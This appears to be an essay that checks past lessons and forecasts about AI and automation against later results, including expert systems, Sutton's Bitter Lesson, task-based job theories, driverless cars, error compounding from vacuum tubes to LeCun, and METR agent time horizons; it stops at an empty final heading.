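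At the 1984 panel, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built R1) described what some researchers were already calling an "AI Winter". In his worst case, the government's Strategic Computing Initiative and the Fifth Generation would both fail within five years, start-ups would go out of business, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He thought neither this nor a milder version was likely, but a good part of it happened.

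The other panellists recorded by McDermott and colleagues also got some things right and some wrong. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, correctly predicted a shake-out among the makers of AI machines and the expert-system companies. He also predicted that government funding would hold up and probably grow, but the government cut it in 1988.

John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. He thought they would become better informed, because the people he met had modest expectations and he was often the one describing a grander role for the technology. But much of his experience came from Digital, which had been cautious from the start. In 1981 he had said R1 survived partly because it rarely did less than people expected. An audience member told him that other companies, with a lot of money to spend, had high expectations. McDermott had more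 practical success with expert systems than anyone else on the panel, and that success seems to have made him too optimistic about how other customers would react.

Curt Monash followed the software industry during the expert-system era. In *AI memories*, he recalls that Teknowledge, the most heavily promoted expert-system company, had a standard demonstration that used about 40 rules to choose a wine for a meal. When he suggested something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources. That made him suspect the technology was hard to use, and he writes that he should have paid more attention.

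### Testing the lessons on systems that learn

Decades after the panel, Eric Jang wrote in *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019) that much of the transcript could have come from his own time. That is fair as a comment on publicity and expectations, but the technical lessons of the 1980s have not held up in the same way.

The lesson that **people must enter the knowledge by hand** did not hold. Language models are one counterexample, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, is another. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of the game, learned by playing against itself, and won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. People still write example answers for language models and rate their outputs, but they don't have to state any rules.

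Experts still can't say everything they know, so the observation behind the lesson was correct. But the inference that programs would therefore never have that knowledge was wrong. Some of the people involved knew that it held only as long as programs couldn't learn. McDermott wrote in 1981 that adding rules bit by bit tends to make a program convoluted, "given our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". Schank told the panel that researchers had to put tremendous amounts of knowledge into their systems "or else get them to learn them on their own". Anyone who remembered the bottleneck but forgot this condition would have been too pessimistic once learning worked.

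**Success on a small problem does not scale.** This lesson largely held for hand-written rules, because people had to check how each new rule interacted with the old ones. At the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State rightly criticised the belief that faster machines running 30,000 rules would be enough. The same criticism would have been badly wrong about neural networks.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how well language models of many sizes predicted text. When model size and the amount of data were chosen well, the error fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computing power reduced the error by about 11%. This reduction is small, but it continued steadily across many orders of magnitude, and the larger models could do things the smaller ones could not. The strongest systems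 of late 2026 were built by enormously scaling up this method and adding further training.

A narrower version of the lesson still holds: good results on a small test may not carry over to real work. R1's 50 orders are an example, and so is GPT-4's bar exam score, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

**Systems break outside their domain.** This lesson held in part. Current models cover such a wide domain that the original form of the problem has mostly gone. The same chatbot can discuss an infection, plan a computer order and write the program that checks the order. But learned systems still fail in ways that their general level of skill would not lead a user to expect.

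Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. The attacking programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, even though ordinary amateurs could beat them. Their main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surround it, a threat KataGo did not detect until too late. A strong amateur learned the trick and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. Researchers later tried several defences, but new attacks got past all of them.

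The old lesson is still useful for deciding whether to rely on a system unsupervised, but much less useful for predicting whether a system will be able to do a new task. KataGo had this weakness while playing better than every human professional, so anyone who took the weakness as proof of shallow ability would have underestimated its play in normal games.

The lesson that **commercial promises outrun results** has held often enough to take seriously. After its Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promoted it for choosing cancer treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project, then shelved it without using it on patients. ChatGPT was an exception. OpenAI released it as a research preview with little promotion in November 2022, and by October 2025 it had about 800 million weekly users.

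Even where the lesson holds, it applies to deployment, not capability. In 2017, the same year the press reported the failure in Texas, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that experience has repeatedly misled AI researchers about which methods work best. Researchers build their understanding of a problem into a program and find it satisfying when the program improves. Then progress levels off, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computation, through search or learning, overtakes it.

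His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as though the available computing power were fixed. This is nearly true over a single project. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project but about a thousandfold in twenty years. A researcher who adds knowledge to a program learns within months that it helped, but the evidence that another approach would have done better takes decades to appear. This delay fits Kahneman and Klein's account of how people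 become overconfident.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved elsewhere. The networks that took over computer vision have a human idea built in, that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. People also design the networks and prepare the training data. Brooks added that ever-growing computation was expensive and that computer chips were improving more slowly.

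The objection about cost has been a poor forecast, because developers kept increasing their spending and the models kept improving. The objection about design is stronger, although it has weakened somewhat now that one design, the transformer, handles text, images and sound with fairly small changes. The Fifth Generation project supports Brooks about design. It built powerful parallel computers, but they ran logic programs, which gained little from the extra computation. Sutton would probably agree, since his claim is about methods that keep improving as computation grows.

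Even language models are a disputed example. They use huge amounts of computation, but they learn from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview, Sutton said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Sutton's essay has two weaknesses as evidence about forecasting. He chose his cases in hindsight and did not look for projects that bet on computation and failed. He also gives no dates, so a researcher who had accepted his argument in 1985 would have known which kind of method to back, but not whether it would take ten years or fifty to succeed. Sutton drew his lesson from decades in the same field as the researchers he criticises, so long experience does not always lead people to the view he thinks misled them.

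## What rule-based automation suggested computers could not do

Programmers of ordinary software ran into the same difficulty as the builders of expert systems, which led many people to conclude that a computer cannot do a task if nobody can write down the steps. This conclusion assumes that writing down the steps is the only way to get a program that does the task.

### Turing's replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing questioned Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything." He wrote that machines often surprised him because nobody sees all the consequences of their own instructions at once. He also proposed writing a simple "child" program and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

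Turing also answered an argument similar to the programmers'. It held that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells them what to do in every situation. Turing thought this confused rules that people consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light, with the natural laws that govern how they behave. A person can lack a complete set of conscious rules and still behave in ways a machine could reproduce.

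But Turing had no working child program to show, and for the next fifty years businesses mostly bought computers that ran hand-written rules.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) based a theory of jobs on the limits programmers had found in rule-based automation. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people do not understand the rules well enough to put them into code. To explain why so many everyday tasks are non-routine, they quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." Their examples of non-routine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

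They also separated manual tasks from those that involve thinking or dealing with people, which gave four categories:

| Category | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, thinking or dealing with people | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller work | Replace many workers |
| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace many workers |
| Non-routine, thinking or dealing with people | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing | Make workers more productive |
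| Non-routine manual | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks | Little effect either way |

To test the theory, Autor and colleagues used a US government dictionary that rates more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. They chose five of these ratings to represent the kinds of task, combined them with data on who held which job from 1960 to 1998, and scaled each rating so that the 1960 average was 50. From 1970 to 1998, the average for routine cognitive work fell from 53 to 44, while the average for non-routine work with people rose from 51 to 62. Routine work was still growing in the 1960s, before most industries had computers, and the later shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest.

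Industries that did more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers. For two industries 10 percentage points apart in their share of routine work in 1960, the economists' equation predicted a 19-point gap in their computer-use rankings by 1997. But routine work accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in computer use among the 140 industries. The ratings were also rough, because the economists used finger dexterity to measure routine manual work, and dexterity is useful in many jobs that are still hard to automate with robots.

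This is good evidence about how employers used computers, but nearly all the software in those four decades followed rules people had written. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks in a footnote, as a technology still in development that had played little part so far. Their data therefore could not show what would happen once software that learned from examples worked well.

### The left turn

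Frank Levy and Richard Murnane took the argument to a wider audience in a 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005), a paper adapted from the book, sets two conditions for a computer to replace a person at a task. Someone must be able to represent the information in a form the computer can use and express the processing as rules.

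Levy and Murnane's definition of rules included those that machine learning methods, such as neural networks, estimate from past cases. One of their examples was a program for assessing mortgage applications. Statisticians had used old loans to work out how well each of fourteen items on the form predicted default. Another example was the MIT telephone line, where software could match a spoken name such as "Larry Brown" to the directory. A caller who rambled about a physics professor, possibly named Smith, would have been much harder to handle.

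They underestimated how far learning from examples could go. They thought some tasks were beyond both hand-written and learned rules, "at least today". Their examples included a lawyer writing a convincing brief, a janitor making sense of an unfamiliar room, and a doctor reading a patient's body language while making a first diagnosis. They also expected people to keep handling new problems, including writing the new rules to solve them.

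Levy and Murnane's best-known example is a truck driver turning left against traffic. The driver faces oncoming cars, traffic lights, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman. They wrote that putting the driver's knowledge into software was "at present enormously difficult" except in highly structured situations. The columnist John Naughton quotes their book's version of the example in a blog post, *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*. He admitted that ten years earlier he would have put city driving on his own list of things computers could not do.

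### Two paradoxes

Autor returned to the problem in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), which gave it the name economists now use. Polanyi's paradox is that people do many tasks easily without being able to explain how, which makes those tasks hard to program. Autor described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, as factories do for robots, or let a program infer the rules from examples. He thought Google's self-driving car relied heavily on the first method because it needed detailed maps prepared in advance.

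Autor was unsure how far the second method, machine learning, would go. Some researchers expected learning programs to match people as data and computing power grew, while others thought the programs would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. He still considered the obstacles to automating judgement and common sense immense.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers do well at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined seeing and walking over many millions of years, so people do them without conscious effort, while abstract reasoning is recent.

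Polanyi's and Moravec's paradoxes lead to different forecasts for writing. Nobody can fully explain how to write a persuasive letter, so Polanyi's paradox suggests that writing one should be hard to automate. Moravec's paradox gives no particular reason to expect that. Moravec's paradox has been the better guide here, since language models wrote fluent letters well before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen.

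But a lack of data may explain the gap better than evolution does. The internet supplied enormous amounts of text, but no comparable record exists of how a hand grips a wet glass. If data is the main obstacle, the gap should narrow as robot makers collect more of it. The history of image recognition supports this explanation, because programs improved quickly once they had very large sets of labelled pictures to learn from.

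### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

By 2013 some researchers had noticed that the old boundary was moving. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, quoted the 2003 passage about city driving and handwriting and replied that computers could now do much of both. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) credited the routine/non-routine division with accurate predictions so far, but thought it would fail for the twenty-first century. They argued that it was already technically possible to automate almost any task given enough data, apart from tasks that ran into one of three bottlenecks:

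- **Perception and manipulation**, such as finding and handling irregular objects in a cluttered home.
- **Creative intelligence**, the ability to produce ideas or objects that are both new and valuable.
- **Social intelligence**, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others.

They thought computers were unlikely to take over work that depended heavily on these abilities within "the next decade or two".

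Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to automating creativity was stating human values clearly enough to encode them in a program. For conversation, they thought it was that people have a great deal of common sense that they find hard to articulate, and someone would have to provide it to the program. Both reasons assume that a person must write the knowledge down, which Frey and Osborne had rejected as an assumption for driving.

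Frey and Osborne's evidence about conversation was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs had failed to convince judges that they were human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a similar test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a program, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. A short chat is much easier than negotiating a contract, but Frey and Osborne had chosen this kind of test as evidence, and the result changed within twelve years.

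"The Future of Employment" predicted in 2013 that algorithms would learn from large databases of code how to write programs to order, and would eventually improve on human programmers. Few forecasts from that year look as good. Yet the paper gave developers of software applications only about a 4% chance of automation. It based its estimates for each occupation on how much creativity, social skill and dexterity the job seemed to need, so a mistaken assumption about what would limit automation outweighed its correct argument about programming.

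### Driverless cars

People misjudged driverless cars in both directions. In March 2004, the year Levy and Murnane's book came out, DARPA held a race of about 140 miles for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005. But the desert had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, so Levy and Murnane could reasonably keep the left turn as an example of what computers could not do when they revised their paper in 2006.

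Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. Naughton recounts that the first goal, driving 100,000 miles on public roads, took less than a year. The cars then took another year and a half to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes around San Francisco Bay. A run failed if the human driver took the wheel or touched the brakes. So within a few years of the book, a computer could make the left turn, though with a person ready to take over.

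The cars got past Polanyi's paradox largely by learning. *Learning to Drive* (2018), from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, describes using neural networks trained on labelled data to recognise objects and predict what they will do next. Waymo's researchers also trained an experimental model to drive by copying people. Copying alone was not enough, because the model could not edge around a parked car and got stuck after drifting off its path. It handled both situations after Waymo added artificial examples of such trouble and extra penalties during training. The engineers had to work out what the examples lacked, but nobody had to put a driver's knowledge into words.

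Later predictions about self-driving cars were too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. In an undated slide presentation, Osborne claimed that automating mass-market cars "just requires the right algorithm". Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Ford's partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 without launching the promised service.

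One reason for the optimism was that a car can look finished long before it is safe. Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's project, estimated around 2013 that its car could go about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake. At that rate, 99.8% of 100-mile demonstrations would be free of major mistakes, but Thrun still considered the risk far too high for the public. Demonstrations could also hide how much help a vehicle needed. In *RoboTruckers* (2021), Karen Levy, who studies truckers, describes a self-driving truck that carried beer 120 miles across Colorado with a safety driver on board and an escort of four patrol cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks.

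Forecasts about truckers' jobs also got deployment wrong. Karen Levy cites a 2016 White House report that predicted driverless technology would threaten or substantially alter at least 80% of heavy-truck driving jobs, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that trucking would lose about 300,000 jobs a year. Levy expected slower change because truckers also inspect vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers, and because new laws and public trust take time. She also repeated the older argument about tacit knowledge, writing that robots might never fully grasp some of what driving involves.

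*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week with no one behind the wheel, though remote staff can help a car that runs into problems. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned that the software keeps changing, so data from older miles may be weak evidence about the current cars.

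On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. The state called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no injuries or collisions, but stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while rides on city streets continued. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

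That outcome would have surprised many forecasters. Karen Levy, like others at the time, thought self-driving systems did best on highways, because city streets have more pedestrians and less predictable obstacles. The outcome also gives Frank Levy and Murnane a little support, because police directing traffic, one of the difficulties they listed, still caused trouble 22 years later. But the cars handled the other difficulties they listed well enough to carry passengers every day without a driver.

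### How the other limits fared

The evidence is best for driving because crashes and miles are easy to count. For the other tasks, tests often cover only part of the work the forecasters had in mind.

Medical diagnosis is an example. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which a doctor or an AI system asked questions and ordered tests. Microsoft's best system was right in about 85% of cases, while a group of experienced doctors, who could not consult reference works or colleagues, averaged 20%. This is strong evidence against the idea that diagnosis requires rules nobody can state. However, the exercise supplied all information as text, so it did not test whether a computer could notice that a patient was avoiding eye contact.

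| Task | Forecast limit | Where it stood in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Very hard outside highly structured situations (Levy and Murnane) | Over half a million driverless rides a week, but freeway rides suspended |
| Medical diagnosis | Non-routine, so computers would assist doctors (Autor and colleagues) | AI beat unaided doctors on difficult written cases in Microsoft's 2025 test |
| Legal and other writing | No one could state the rules for a convincing brief (Levy and Murnane) | Models write fluent briefs, but courts found invented citations in hundreds of filings |
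| Programming | Writing rules for new problems would stay human (Levy and Murnane) | Anthropic's engineers use agents that write and edit whole files |
| Manual work | Irregular objects and cluttered homes would stay difficult (Frey and Osborne) | Robots are common in warehouses, but a home robot put on sale in 2025 relied on remote operators for unfamiliar chores |

Of the predicted limits, those on thinking and writing have held up worst, and the one on manual work has held up best. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. Contest problems are short and precisely stated, but they are new, and Levy and Murnane had expected solving new problems to remain human work.

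A legal brief drafted by a language model may be well written and persuasive but cite cases that don't exist, so a lawyer still has to check them. Invented citations are a serious objection to filing a model's draft unread. But they are a different kind of failure from the one people expected, and they don't support the old claim that a computer could not write a brief.

### Explanation or forecast?

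The routine/non-routine division described rule-based software well, but it failed mainly as a forecast of what computers could do once they could learn from examples. The economist Daniel Susskind similarly argues that economists who analyse work task by task have often underestimated new technology, and he too uses driving as an example.

Experience with older software probably contributed to this error. Autor and colleagues traced the basic abilities of computers back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which followed instructions on punched cards, and treated the need for explicit instructions as a limit "at present". They thanked Randall Davis and Peter Szolovits of MIT, who had both worked on expert systems, for advice on AI. That does not show that either man caused the error, and someone without such a background could have made it, as Naughton did. He attributed his error to possible ignorance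 of robotics.

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) is defensible because it sought to explain why employers had come to want more college graduates, and that explanation did not depend on what neural networks would do in 2025. It estimated that its theory accounted for about 60% of the shift between 1970 and 1998. It said that non-routine thinking tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers. It also warned that a machine can replace part of a job without copying everything the worker does. Cash machines, for example, took over much of bank tellers' work even though they could not verify signatures.

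The defence is weaker for the 2004 book, because Levy and Murnane used the division to advise schools. MIT News described Levy as asking how to prepare people for non-routine work, "the kind that computers cannot do". That advice depends on what computers can do once the pupils grow up. A five-year-old who started school in 2004 would have finished university around 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

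## Unreliable hardware and the argument that errors compound

People learned from the computing machines of the 1940s that if every step of a long job has to go right, even a small chance of error per step will usually make the whole job fail. People still make this argument about AI, sometimes with the same formula.

### From vacuum tubes to a formula

At first, several of ENIAC's roughly 18,000 vacuum tubes burned out almost every day, so the machine was down about half the time. Most tubes failed while the machine was warming up or cooling down, when their heaters were under the most stress. Engineers eventually cut the rate to about one tube every two days, and J. Presper Eckert later said his staff could find the failed tube within 15 minutes. The longest run without a failure, in 1954, lasted 116 hours.

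One failure every two days among 18,000 tubes is about one failure per tube per century. Each tube was very reliable, but ENIAC needed all of them to work. In a machine with ten times as many equally reliable tubes, one would fail about every five hours. With a thousand times as many, one would fail about every three minutes, and a day-long calculation would practically never finish.

This worry comes from multiplying probabilities. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%.

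The chance of finishing falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, where e = 1 − p is the chance of error per step. That is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and about 690 at 0.1%. An engineer can use this rule to work out how long a job current parts will support. Forecasting the next machine also requires a guess about how fast the parts will improve, which can't be derived from the rule.

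### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann, who had used ENIAC for hydrogen bomb calculations, took up the problem in lectures at Caltech in 1952. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1956) showed that a designer can get reliable results from unreliable parts by using more of them and taking a majority vote of their outputs.

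In the simplest version, three parts do the same step and the machine takes the majority answer. The majority is right if all three parts are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together these make

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.99 the result is about 0.9997, so the error rate drops from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. A job of 100 steps then succeeds about 97% of the time instead of 37%. This requires three times the hardware and something to count the votes.

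Voting helps only if the parts are right more often than wrong. If each part is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, and parts that are right 51% of the time gain only half a percentage point. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalled trying to prove that enough majority-voting units, each barely better than a coin toss, would make a reliable computer. Von Neumann was the project's consultant.

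The 97% also assumes that the vote-counter never fails. Suppose instead that it reports the wrong answer with probability ε. An error rate of η among the inputs then becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

which can't fall below ε however good the inputs are. If ε is above one in six, repeated rounds of voting drift towards a coin toss. Von Neumann's fuller design carried each signal on a bundle of wires, and with enough wires the chance of an overall error fell towards zero. But the bundles could run to thousands of wires, and the parts still had to be fairly good. Warren McCulloch, who had helped to found the mathematical study of neurons, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, because it required better neurons than real brains have.

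Gács (1986) explained that a design like this needs so many parts working at once because information stored anywhere in an unreliable machine decays, and the machine has to keep repairing it.

Von Neumann and Richard Hamming both used unreliable machines and invented ways to work around their failures. They are a biased sample, since people who gave up on long computations had less reason to publish, but they show that this experience did not make everyone pessimistic.

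### What became of the worry

In 1958 Jack Morton, a vice-president of Bell Labs, called the difficulty of building larger machines "the tyranny of numbers". More parts meant more connections, and workers soldered most of them by hand. ENIAC had about five million soldered joints.

Transistors, which have no heater to burn out, were already replacing tubes by then. Within about a year of Morton's article, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce had each devised an integrated circuit, which puts many transistors and their connections on one piece of material. A large chip now contains tens of billions of transistors and can run for years.

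So most of the improvement came from better parts, and designers kept three-way voting mainly for machines whose failure would be a disaster. The computer that steered the Saturn V moon rocket had three copies of its logic and used the majority result. Ordinary server memory uses a descendant of Hamming's codes, which typically adds eight bits to every 64 bits of data and can correct any single wrong bit and detect any two. This takes 12.5% more storage, whereas keeping three copies would take 200% more.

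Anyone who applied the product rule in 1946 to a machine with a billion parts would have made a wrong forecast, even with correct arithmetic, because they held p fixed. It is unclear how many people did this. The sceptics who expected ENIAC to fail much more often than it did made their prediction before it ran, and may have based it on experience with radios and other equipment that had far fewer tubes.

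### LeCun's version

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the product rule to argue that language models had no future in their current form. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before it. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. His slides, quoted by PPC Land, include the condition "assuming independence of errors".

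LeCun also posted the argument as a thread, which survives on a Japanese page called *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"). In the thread, he wrote that training could make e smaller but could not eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require non-autoregressive models.

At an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Models that reason at length often write more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem and still get it right, so either their error rate is far below 0.1% or a wrong token does not always ruin the answer.

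LeCun's argument needs two assumptions, and critics have disputed both. One is that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. Most tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are almost determined by the text before them, so the risk is concentrated in the much smaller number where the model has a real choice. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself because its training data pulls it back towards the truth.

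The other assumption is that an answer can never recover once it has gone wrong. This is reasonable for a model that must give its final answer immediately, but much less reasonable for one that can write a draft, notice a mistake and redo the calculation, or run a program and read the error message. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), an essay on a Stanford website, accepts LeCun's algebra and argues that the dispute is about whether these two assumptions describe the systems people use, especially those that check their own output with a verifier.

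Recovery makes a large difference. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 20% chance per step of noticing and repairing the error. Its chance of being on track settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, and is about the same after 10,000 steps as after 100. Without recovery, it would have a 37% chance of being on track after 100 steps and almost no chance after 1,000.

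LeCun spent his career on systems that learn, and he did not base the argument on old hardware. His case therefore tests whether the lesson of the tube era applies to AI, but it is not evidence of how working in that era affects a forecaster. The argument has predicted progress poorly so far, because language models kept writing one token at a time while the tasks they could finish got much longer.

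### Measuring the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this length as a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. The 80% horizon is the length at which the agent is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

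To find an agent's 50% time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI agent then attempts each task six times independently. METR fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the task, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check, so the horizon does not extend to all kinds of work. The people who set the times were also new to each project, so an employee who knew the code might need less than two hours.

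Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the product rule to METR's data. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

0.5^(t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that manages a day's work half the time will manage two days' work a quarter of the time. The model also fixes the 80% horizon. Setting the expression equal to 0.8 gives t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. The 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of the 50% one.

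Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. He did not claim that the rate was exactly constant, or that the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

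The next models fitted a constant failure rate less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. Its parameter k is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls. k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. On Hamilton's curve the ratio of the two horizons is 0.32^(1/k), which is 0.32 for a constant rate and 0.15 for k = 0.6. Agents are therefore better at very long tasks, and worse at short ones, than a constant rate implies.

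### Does the failure rate really fall?

Agents' failure rate can fall as they get further into a task even if they never recover from a mistake, so a falling rate doesn't by itself show that they find and fix their early errors. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 50% chance of failure per hour and the other half 5%. Agents would succeed on 72.5% of one-hour tasks. If that hourly success rate stayed constant, they would succeed on 28% of four-hour tasks. They would actually succeed on 44%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier kind.

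Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this: a curve like METR's, however precisely measured, can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated runs do show that tasks differ a great deal. In an analysis Zhao cites, all of an AI's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR found a similar pattern near GPT-5's horizon, where the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third.

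Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, using a task whose steps a program could check one by one. In all four, the model did worse on the same first steps when it had to do twice as many steps in total. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the drop. These results are worse than the product rule predicts, since it assumes that a step is equally hard wherever it occurs.

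The time a task takes humans may not be an even measure of its difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

We can't tell from the newest models which curve is right, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the suite it introduced that January. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish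 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it barely affected how fast horizons were doubling.

The uncertainty is greatest for high reliability, which much useful work requires. Ord noted that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and that the data don't show which curve to prefer.

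According to Ord, k hardly changed from older models to newer ones, while the failure rate fell by about the same proportion at every point in a task. This resembles the history of hardware, where longer runs came mainly from better parts. A forecaster who accepted the product rule in 2023 but expected e to keep shrinking would have done much better than one who considered the exponent decisive.

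### A million steps without a mistake

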